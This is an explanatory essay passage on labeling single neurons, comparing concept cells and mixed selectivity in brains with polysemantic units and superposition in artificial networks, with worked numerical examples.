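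Plaut and McClelland also argue that nobody can prove a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. Their deeper objection is that "one thing" is hard to define. They imagine Bowers eating a piece of toast for breakfast, which he had never seen before and so must have recognised from his experience of other toast. A single unit for all toast would miss differences that sometimes matter, such as the type of bread or whether it has Marmite on it. If each piece he had seen had its own unit, recognising a new one would depend on many units at once, which is a distributed representation.

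In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers responds that grandmother cell theory concerns only familiar categories that a person can identify, and that nobody has proposed a neuron for every piece of toast. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit is enough, and neurons earlier in the visual system can supply the details.

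Bowers makes the same complaint about a 2017 experiment by Chang and Tsao. They found that neurons in monkeys respond to separate dimensions along which faces vary, and that about 200 of these neurons together describe a face. They concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. But the monkeys were looking at human faces they didn't know, and no version of grandmother cell theory predicts a dedicated neuron for a stranger. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) argue that most of the evidence against grandmother cells has this flaw.

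Bowers is right about the monkey experiment, but his reply doesn't apply to the human recordings, because the researchers deliberately used people and places their patients knew.

The difficulty in the human recordings is that each neuron seems to respond to many things. According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli a neuron responds to might all be of the same person. They point out that a neuron for one thing responds to only one of all the things the patient knows, and that fraction is its sparseness. Even if the sparseness were 0.2 percent, the bottom of the likely range, the patient could know only 500 things.

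Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, would rather drop the categories. They argue that grandmother cells and distributed representations lie on one continuum, that real data often can't separate them, and that researchers should measure sparseness instead. Much of the disagreement does come down to what each side means by the term:

| Meaning of "grandmother cell" | What the human recordings show |
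|---|---|
| The only neuron for one thing | Researchers would have almost no chance of finding it among a billion neurons |
| One of many neurons that respond to one thing only (Gross) | No set of pictures can prove it, and some neurons respond to two things |
| A neuron that responds most strongly to one familiar category (Bowers) | Weak responses to similar things are allowed, but equally strong responses to unrelated things would count against it |

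Labeling artificial neurons involves the same choice. Huang and colleagues' definition of a correct label is about as strict as Gross's. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations can support only a claim like Bowers's, that the neuron responds most to one kind of thing.

### Mr. T but not Rocky

When a concept cell responds to two things, they are often related. A day after the first recording, for example, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. "Mr. T" is too narrow a label for this neuron, and "actors in *Rocky*" is too broad. Arruda and Quian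 Quiroga think such neurons reflect associations a person has formed through experience, which needn't match any named category.

*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* gives another example, a neuron that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and its written name.

 The same neuron responded to anise, which gives many liquorice sweets their flavour, so the label "liquorice" is nearly right but not quite.

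A response to a written name is stronger evidence that a neuron stands for one thing than a response to a picture. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. Labeling the other 228 with the name of a person or object may go too far, because their responses could depend on something visible in the picture.

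Some researchers have proposed that neurons in this region respond to visual features, so two faces excite the same neuron because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and set the threshold for a response at just two standard deviations above resting activity, so many of the responses it counted may have been chance fluctuations. They add that the responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture, which is late for visual processing. Visual similarity also can't easily explain a response to a written name, though it could still explain the responses of neurons that respond only to pictures.

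### The same person in two stories

A label such as "Jackie Chan" is more useful if the neuron responds to him in the same way wherever he appears. That consistency was in doubt because neurons in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) told nine patients short stories to test whether human neurons respond consistently across contexts.

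For each session, the researchers chose two people, at least one of whom had excited a neuron earlier, and wrote two stories about each, set in different times and places. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Five of the 21 sessions used places instead of people. The patients heard the stories with pictures, then retold them from memory.

Of the 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other during the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. With the threshold Rey and colleagues used, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than a quarter of the time. When the patients retold the stories, none of the 22 responsive neurons that the researchers could still test showed a difference between the two stories.

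Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses were similar enough to count as equivalent, and in at least 95 percent of cases they were. A program that combined all the recorded neurons identified the person 84 percent of the time but the story only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent for each. One weakness is that both stories used the same picture of the person, but the results were much the same when patients retold the stories without seeing a picture of the person.

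### Separate neurons for the picture and the question

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead of the story. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients over 49 sessions. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Older?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session had 300 trials, enough to compare each neuron's response to every picture under every question.

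The pictures affected 597 neurons. One responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. The question had no significant overall effect on the responses of 524 of the 597 (88 percent). Some of those responses may have varied slightly with the question, because Bausch and colleagues used a strict threshold that would miss small effects. Still, a program trained on the neurons' responses under some questions could identify the picture under the others more than 99 percent of the time. So for most of these neurons, a short label describing the picture remains accurate when the question changes.

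Bausch and colleagues chose the four pictures from about 100 they had tried earlier that day, looking for ones that excited neurons, so the count of 597 doesn't show how common such neurons are. Four pictures are also too few to show that a neuron responds to only one thing. At a sparseness of 0.54 percent, a neuron that responds to one of them would have a 98 percent chance of responding to none of the other three.

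The question affected 200 neurons, about 6 percent of the total, when chance would have produced about three. One neuron became more active during every picture if the trial had begun with "Older?", but not after any other question. It would have seemed to respond to pictures in general if the experimenters had asked only "Older?", and to nothing if they had never asked it.

This seems to conflict with the results of Rey and colleagues, who found almost no effect of context. At the rate Bausch and colleagues found in the same two brain regions, Rey and colleagues should have seen more than 40 such neurons. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments varied different things. Rey and colleagues varied the story, which gives a person new surroundings, while Bausch and colleagues varied the question, which changes what the patient has to do with the picture.

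Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, a form of mixed selectivity. One fired for a picture of a train when the question was which image was brighter, but not when either the picture or the question was different. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain mostly links a picture to a question by activating separate neurons for each. In recordings from four patients, picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the experiment and continued after it, though it was statistically significant in only three of the six sessions where they could test for it.

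## Why do some brain neurons respond to mixtures?

Bausch and colleagues found few neurons with mixed selectivity, which means responding to a combination of variables. Researchers have found it much more often in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, but for a long time they mostly ignored such neurons as too hard to interpret. One explanation is that mixing helps the brain by letting later neurons carry out computations that they couldn't if each of their inputs responded to only one variable.

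### Pure, linear and nonlinear

For example, in an experiment reported in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder, 2024), two monkeys saw two displays of dots, one after the other, and judged whether the number of dots was the same. A coloured cue then showed them how to answer. If the numbers were different, red meant they should release the bar they were holding and blue meant they should keep holding it. If the numbers were the same, the colours had the opposite meanings.

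The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four neurons after the cue appears.

| Neuron | Same, red | Same, blue | Different, red | Different, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed, one combination | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nonlinear mixed, two combinations | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The pure neuron responds only to the monkey's decision. The linear mixed neuron responds to both the decision and the cue color, and their effects add up. A "different" decision adds 10 spikes whatever the cue color, and a blue cue adds 5 whatever the decision. Mixed selectivity is nonlinear when no such sum gives the neuron's firing rates, which statisticians call an interaction. For the neuron that fires for one combination, changing the cue from red to blue adds no spikes after a "same" decision and 10 after a "different" one.

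The neuron that fires for two combinations produces 15 spikes per second whenever the monkey should release the bar and 5 whenever it should hold on. Its average is 10 for "same", for "different", for red and for blue. A researcher who compared only those averages would conclude that it responds to neither variable, while one who sorted the trials by the correct action would call it a pure action neuron. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) warn in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that "variable" is a vague term, and that whether a neuron counts as selective or mixed can depend on how researchers divide up the task.

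### A problem that pure neurons can't solve

Let x be 1 if the numbers were different and 0 if they were the same, and let y be 1 for a blue cue and 0 for a red one. The monkey should release the bar when exactly one of x and y is 1. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR).

Now suppose that a later neuron has to signal "release", and that it receives input from one neuron carrying x and another carrying y. In the simplest model, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. This is a linear readout. With weights a and b and threshold t, it gives the right answer only if all four of these conditions hold:

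- same, red (stay silent): 0 ≤ t
- different, red (fire): a > t
- same, blue (fire): b > t
- different, blue (stay silent): a + b ≤ t

The second and third conditions together give a + b > 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a linear mixed neuron doesn't help, because its firing rate is already a weighted sum of x and y.

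The problem disappears if the readout also receives input from a neuron that carries the product xy, which is 1 only for "different, blue". The third neuron in the table is of this kind. The readout can then use the formula

XOR = x + y − 2xy

which gives 0 for "same, red", 1 for "different, red", 1 for "same, blue" and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for "different, blue". A threshold of one half separates the two answers.

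If x and y are the axes of a graph, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The product neuron adds a third axis and lifts one corner off the page, so a flat plane can divide the corners in any way. A linear readout of x and y can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign "fire" or "stay silent" to the four situations. Adding xy lets it produce all 16.

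The number of axes needed to specify the positions of all the points is called the dimensionality of the activity. Here it rises from two to three. Any number of additional pure or linear mixed neurons would have left it at two. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue on these grounds that highly specialised neurons prevent a linear readout from producing several responses that depend on more than one variable. (Superposition has a different benefit, which is to save neurons.)

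### Twenty-four conditions

The best-known evidence that the brain uses nonlinear mixing comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They reanalysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. In the recognition task, the monkeys saw another sequence and had to release a bar if it matched. In the recall task, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, which gave 24 conditions across the two tasks.

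Most of the neurons responded to at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial, and a large proportion showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if C had come first.

Rigotti and colleagues then tested whether information about a variable survives when no single neuron is selective for it in the usual sense. To remove a neuron's selectivity for the task, for example, they added noise to its activity until its average firing rate was the same in recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A program that read the whole population could still identify the task, with accuracy that was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkeys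 had more objects to remember. The program could also identify the first and second objects after the same treatment.

The two-combination neuron in the table helps to explain how this is possible. Its rate alone reveals nothing about whether the monkey decided "same" or "different". But if another neuron shows that the cue was blue, a rate of 15 means "same" and a rate of 5 means "different". (A linear readout of these two neurons couldn't extract the decision, because that is another exclusive-or problem, but the information is there.)

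To estimate dimensionality, Rigotti and colleagues counted the ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to the conditions that a linear readout of the neurons could reproduce. If N is that number, the dimensionality is approximately

d = log₂ N

With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴ possible assignments, or about 16.8 million, so d can't exceed 24. The neurons reached this maximum, so a linear readout could perform any yes-or-no task based on those conditions. Simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise reached fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 assignments.

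Rigotti and colleagues got the figure of 24 by enlarging the population of 237 recorded neurons. They made new neurons by copying recorded ones and relabeling the objects, so that one neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became another's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the unrecorded neurons are about as varied as the recorded ones, and that no object is special. They also combined neurons recorded at different times as if they had been active together.

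Neurons could also reach 24 dimensions without nonlinear mixing if 24 of them each responded to only one, different condition, like grandmother cells for the experiment's conditions. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out in their data because most neurons responded in many conditions and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

### When the monkeys made mistakes

If the brain needs high dimensionality to choose the right response, dimensionality should be lower when an animal gets the answer wrong. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, using the 121 neurons for which they had enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 (one for each combination of objects) on correct trials, but significantly lower on error trials.

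The monkeys didn't seem to have forgotten the objects, because a program could identify both of them from the neurons' activity as accurately on error trials as on correct ones. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when Rigotti and colleagues removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part instead. So the errors were associated specifically with a loss of nonlinear mixing.

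This is a correlation, and nobody changed the neurons' activity to see whether that would cause mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that influences unrelated to the task and beyond the experimenters' control may have disrupted the mixing. They calculated that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such influences than pure neurons are.

Later evidence on errors is less favourable. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to compare the positions of two squares shown three seconds apart. They measured how much each neuron's preference for a position depended on whether the square came first or second. In the prefrontal cortex, this dependence averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials, so it did not drop on errors. Dang and colleagues caution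 that their data contained so little nonlinear mixing that a further decrease might have been hard to see.

### How common is it?

Rigotti and colleagues found nonlinear mixing in a large proportion of neurons. Dang and colleagues, however, found it in only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 percent) and 29 of 654 neurons (4.4 percent) in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that is also involved in such tasks. Their test had a 5 percent false-positive rate, so they would expect about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons to pass by chance. The prefrontal result is therefore modest, and the parietal result is no evidence of nonlinear mixing.

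However, the regions do seem to differ. Dang and colleagues still found more nonlinear neurons in the prefrontal cortex after accounting for its greater overall selectivity. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (Zhou, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) also reports more nonlinear integration in the prefrontal cortex than in one parietal area, using a different task.

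The share of mixed neurons also depends on which variables are compared. When Dang and colleagues compared the neurons' responses to a square with their activity while the monkey was remembering it, the share of nonlinear prefrontal neurons rose to 11.5 percent. For combinations of position and reward, it was close to chance. A percentage of mixed neurons therefore describes a region during a particular task rather than a fixed property of the region.

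Some prefrontal neurons seem to be selective for only one variable, even in a demanding task. Viswanathan and colleagues recorded 691 neurons while monkeys compared numbers of dots. Of these neurons, 117 were selective for the decision, and 68 of those (58 percent) were selective for nothing else the researchers tested. Before the coloured cue appeared, these neurons could signal "same" or "different" without signalling which numbers the monkey had seen or what movement it would make.

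Such neurons allow learning to carry over to new situations, which is why a brain might not mix everything. A readout trained to recognise "different" from the pure neuron in the table when the cue is red will also work when the cue is blue, without further training. A readout that relied on a neuron responding to only one combination would fail when the cue changed. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that their decision neurons help monkeys apply the same judgment to new pairs of numbers.

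Vaccari and colleagues suggest that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that researchers haven't tested enough. On their view, a neuron as selective as the Jennifer Aniston cell could be a rare extreme on a continuous range of mixtures. The picture neurons that Bausch and colleagues recorded are evidence against extending this view to all concept cells, although that experiment varied only the question.

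### Types of neuron, or none?

Neurons that mix variables could still fall into a small number of types, each mixing them in its own standard proportions. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish this categorical mixing from category-free mixing, where there are no such types. If there are types, one description can cover all the neurons of a type, but otherwise each neuron needs its own.

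In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found no distinct types of neuron in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and reported their answer by choosing one of two ports. The influence of each task variable appeared to be scattered randomly across the neurons. Raposo and colleagues concluded that a single population serves many purposes, and that the rest of the brain reads it differently depending on what the animal needs at the time.

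In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex. Part of their evidence is that neurons sending signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, carried a sustained signal about a single variable, integrated value (roughly, how much the rat stands to gain). They propose that frontal neurons represent specific features and send that information selectively to the regions that use it. If so, a population could look disordered only because researchers had recorded neurons that send signals to different regions together.

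*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test so far, on about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen, and got water for turning it the right way. For each neuron, the researchers estimated the influence of eight variables, including the side on which the image appeared, its contrast, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. The eight estimates for each neuron define a point in an eight-dimensional space, where types of neuron would form clusters.

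A clustering program will find clusters in any cloud of points, so Posani and colleagues compared the results with artificial clouds that had the same overall shape but no real clusters. Only three of the regions with enough neurons to test had significantly better clusters than the artificial clouds: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch. Clustering became weaker in regions further from the senses. When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters appeared again, because different regions specialise in different things.

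Posani and colleagues also measured how flexibly a linear readout could use each region's activity. They took the conditions that the activity distinguished and divided them into two equal groups in many different ways. In almost every region, a linear readout could separate about 90 percent or more of these divisions. However, they counted a division as separable even if the readout was right only 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

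A version of this work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Stefano Fusi, one of its senior authors, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them "the exceptions" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, his colleague Liam Paninski suggests that earlier studies reported specialists because researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can easily miss quieter neurons, which tend to respond to a range of things.

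The mouse results make it unlikely that most cortical regions contain obvious types of neuron, at least for this task. But they don't refute Hirokawa and colleagues, because the analysis didn't sort neurons by where they send their signals. The eight variables also explained only about 16 percent of the variation in a typical neuron's activity. Some of the rest is noise, but some may reflect unmeasured variables, and neurons could fall into types based on those. Fusi himself told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

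### What a label leaves out

Fusi also had advice for researchers who name neurons: "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons." The simulation score shows what can go wrong. Suppose that all four neurons in the table get the label "the numbers were different", and that each of the four situations is equally common. A simulator predicts 10 for "different" and 0 for "same". The scores are then:

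| Neuron | Score for "the numbers were different" |
|---|---|
| Pure | 1.00 |
| Linear mixed | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear mixed, one combination | 0.58 |
| Nonlinear mixed, two combinations | 0.00 |

The linear mixed neuron scores high even though the label omits the cue. The neuron that fires for two combinations scores zero, and would also score zero with the label "blue cue". Yet it is the only one of the four neurons from which a readout could get the correct action directly. A list of what excites this neuron would include both decisions and both colours, but not the rule that connects them. So a low score for every simple label doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant.

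A better label can solve the problem in these small examples. "Different numbers and a blue cue" describes the third neuron perfectly, and "release the bar" describes the fourth. A label that names a combination would also work for the prefrontal neuron that responded mostly to A and D after C in the recall task, because it was active in only a few of the 24 conditions. But most of the neurons that Rigotti and colleagues studied were active in many conditions, at rates that followed no obvious pattern. Fully describing such a neuron might take 24 separate numbers, and these neurons contributed the most to the dimensionality.

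## Are polysemantic units the same as mixed-selectivity neurons?

Neurons that mix task variables resemble polysemantic units in artificial networks because no single word or phrase fits either, and many researchers treat the two as one phenomenon. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) states that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Klindt, Sanborn et al. define mixed selectivity as "representing multiple unrelated features", which is the standard definition of polysemanticity. He et al. call the two notions similar and see a benefit in comparing them. Neuroscientists have mostly asked what mixing is good for, while researchers on artificial networks have mostly tried to get rid of it, so each group could try the other's approach.

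Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish the two terms. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated properties of the input, whereas a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of task variables. Superposition is thought to save neurons, while nonlinear mixing is thought to help a linear readout classify combinations, though it can make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues cite Orhan and Ma's 2015 analysis of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In that model, mixing caused a larger loss of accuracy in recovering the stimuli than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did.

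Treating the two terms as synonyms can lead to weak inferences. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites mixed selectivity as evidence that brains use superposition. But Rigotti and colleagues found mixing of only three task variables among 237 neurons, which doesn't suggest a shortage of neurons. The neurons may also have represented many things that the experiment didn't vary, but the mixing alone doesn't show that.

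The definitions also rest on different kinds of evidence. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as mixed if it responds consistently to several statistically independent variables, and an experimenter can make variables independent by design. Polysemanticity depends on whether the things a unit responds to are "unrelated", which is a matter of judgement. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if mammals count as a single category and two if each species is its own category. Similarly, a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks has two meanings, but the label "the word bank" covers both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares each neuron's average activations for the two senses to separate neurons like this one from those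 that distinguish the senses.

A unit can also look polysemantic because the person labeling it lacks the right concept. A commenter on the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a unit that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. Someone who had never studied physics would see the unit activate when things warm up and when two gases mix, and would conclude that it had two meanings.

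### A or B, A and B

Two units can need different kinds of label even if they receive the same inputs through the same weights. Let a be 1 if a passage mentions a year and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for fruit. An "OR unit" outputs a + b, while an "AND unit" outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| The passage mentions | OR unit | AND unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A year only | 1 | 0 |
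| Fruit only | 1 | 0 |
| A year and fruit | 2 | 1 |

The list "years or fruit" describes when the OR unit is active. It is wrong for the AND unit, because neither a year nor fruit alone activates that unit. The AND unit's label has to state a combination, such as "a year and fruit in the same passage".

The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. The OR unit and the AND unit both have mixed selectivity, linear in the first and nonlinear in the second. The OR unit is also polysemantic, assuming that years and fruit are unrelated. The AND unit arguably isn't, because it responds to only one kind of passage. Even linear mixing doesn't guarantee polysemanticity. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, for which "praise" is a good label. Conversely, a neuron that responds to photographs of two unrelated people is polysemantic,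 but it doesn't have mixed selectivity by their definition if the experimenter varies only the picture.

An explainer given only the strongest activations could easily label the OR unit and the AND unit the same way. Suppose that years and fruit each appear in one passage in 50, independently of each other, and that each passage produces one activation. They appear together in about one passage in 2,500, or 24 of the 60,000 excerpts that OpenAI used. Those 24 passages produce the highest activations in both units, so an explainer given the top five would probably write "a year and fruit in the same passage" for both.

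OpenAI's scoring test might not catch the mistake. It would use five more passages with very high activations and five random ones, and there is an 82 percent chance that none of the random ones mentions a year or fruit. In that case, the AND label would score a perfect 1 for the OR unit. On a large random sample, the same label would score only about 0.20. To tell the units apart, researchers need passages that mention a year or fruit but not both.

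### Why would a unit respond to unrelated things?

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With five features and two numbers, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap.

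Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which one number, h = a − b, stores two features, a and b, that are each either 0 or 1. A later layer treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It makes errors only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and the layer misses both. If each feature occurs with probability p, independently of the other, the expected number of errors is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives p errors, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For features that occur 1 percent of the time, sharing reduces the expected errors from 0.01 to 0.0002 per input.

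Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can compute with features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would suggest a single meaning, and its other meanings would appear only among its weaker activations.

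Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask which features end up sharing. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the pattern of weights for feature i, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and the sum runs over all features, including i. In the earlier example of years, fruit and courtrooms stored in two neurons, each pattern's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. Each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons.

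In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved mathematically, the most important features each get a full dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing helps only if the features' kurtosis, k, is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from occasional extreme values, and it is high for features that are usually zero. If λ is the importance at which a feature gets its own dimension, features share when their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. The lower bound is λ/2 when k is 5 and λ/10 when k is 21. This account is compatible with superposition and predicts that the features that matter most to the network's performance will be the easiest to label.

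Redundancy is a different explanation because it doesn't require a shortage of neurons. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) point out that a network exposed to noise benefits from storing information in a way that can survive errors. Suppose one neuron carries *a*, another carries *b* and a third carries *a* + *b*. If any one of them fails, the other two still give both values. Protecting *a* and *b* with plain copies would take four neurons, while this method takes three, one of which responds to both *a* and *b*.

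Marshall and Kirchner analyse dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. If each layer loses a fraction D of its neurons and the neural code has no redundancy, the information that survives N layers is proportional to (1 − D)^N. With error correction, it can stay at 1 − D. At 20 percent dropout over ten layers, about 11 percent survives without redundancy, and 80 percent can survive with error correction. In their experiments on image networks, more dropout generally produced more redundant activity. But this is indirect evidence about polysemantic units, because they measured patterns across whole layers rather than what single neurons respond to.

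*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that polysemantic units can also arise by accident, even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. As Shi and colleagues explain, the random weights at the start of training can push several features towards the same neuron, and training may leave them there.

### Two features rotated by 45 degrees

The simplest way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition is to rotate the features. Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents amounts a of "years" and b of "fruit". Neuron 1 could carry a and neuron 2 could carry b, and both would be easy to label. Rotating the two patterns by 45 degrees gives:

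neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b

neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fruit | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Years and fruit | 0 | 1.41 |

Now both neurons respond to both subjects. But the patterns for years and fruit are still at right angles, since multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A later layer can therefore recover both features exactly, even when the subjects occur together, by calculating a as 0.71 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2) and b as 0.71 × (neuron 2 − neuron 1). There is no compression, because the layer stores two features in two neurons.

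A trained network may not rotate its features this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that the function each neuron applies to its inputs makes the neurons' own axes special, which can encourage features to line up with them. If that function turned negative numbers into zero, for example, the rotated layer would output (0, 1.41) both for years and fruit together and for twice as much fruit alone. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that this pressure is weak if the features rarely occur together, because the confusion then seldom harms the network's performance. The post also says that rotation probably doesn't explain the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron is strongly active for seemingly unrelated things.

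*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists redundancy and superposition as separate hypotheses about polysemantic neurons. The various causes do predict different things:

| Proposed cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Superposition | More simple directions than neurons, with more sharing among rarer features |
| Limited capacity | Important features with their own neurons, and less important ones sharing |
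| Redundancy | More mixing after noisier training, and features that survive the loss of a neuron |
| Rotation | Simple directions at right angles, and no more of them than neurons |
| Accidents of training | Mixing even with neurons to spare, and different mixtures from different starting weights |

Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A low-scoring label doesn't show which causes are responsible, since any of them could produce one.

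### Does unmixing lose anything?

If mixing is only a way to save space, separating the mixture should recover simpler units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition approximates a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. Anyone who knew all the feature directions could, with high probability, "unfold" the small network's activations into those of the larger one. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. A rotation would be even easier to undo, because that requires only a change of axes.

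Some mixtures do computational work, though. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, so for x = 3 and y = 2 it is (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes neurons that approximate the two squares. Each neuron responds to both x and y, so it looks polysemantic, although the problem involves only two variables and no superposition. Labeling the neurons "x is large" and "y is large" would leave out the step that makes the multiplication possible. The post acknowledges that x + y and x − y could also be considered the natural features, which would mean the neurons aren't polysemantic.

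The AND unit raises the same difficulty. Splitting it into "years" and "fruit" names its two inputs but leaves out how it combines them. An unmixing method could avoid this loss by treating "years and fruit together" as a single feature. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a complete set of such features could become enormous.

A unit can also do both. Shi and colleagues describe a network, designed by Hänni and colleagues in 2024, that computes whether each possible pair of features is present. Each neuron receives a random selection of features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when at least two of them are present. A later layer detects a particular pair by averaging the neurons that receive both features. Every neuron in this design therefore responds to many unrelated pairs and also computes combinations. The design shows that such networks are possible, but it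 doesn't show that training produces them.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues that even a full list of feature directions would be an incomplete description of a network. Overlapping features interfere with one another differently in each combination, so it can be hard to tell which neurons will pass their thresholds without running the calculation. According to the paper, though, this would matter less if the interference were negligible on realistic inputs.

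### One neuron, several labels

A label that lists several meanings can in principle describe an OR unit completely, and it can score much higher than a label that lists only one. Suppose a neuron has K unrelated meanings that are equally rare, activate it equally strongly, and never occur together. On ordinary text, a label that lists all of them has a simulation score of 1, while an accurate label that lists only one scores about 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five.

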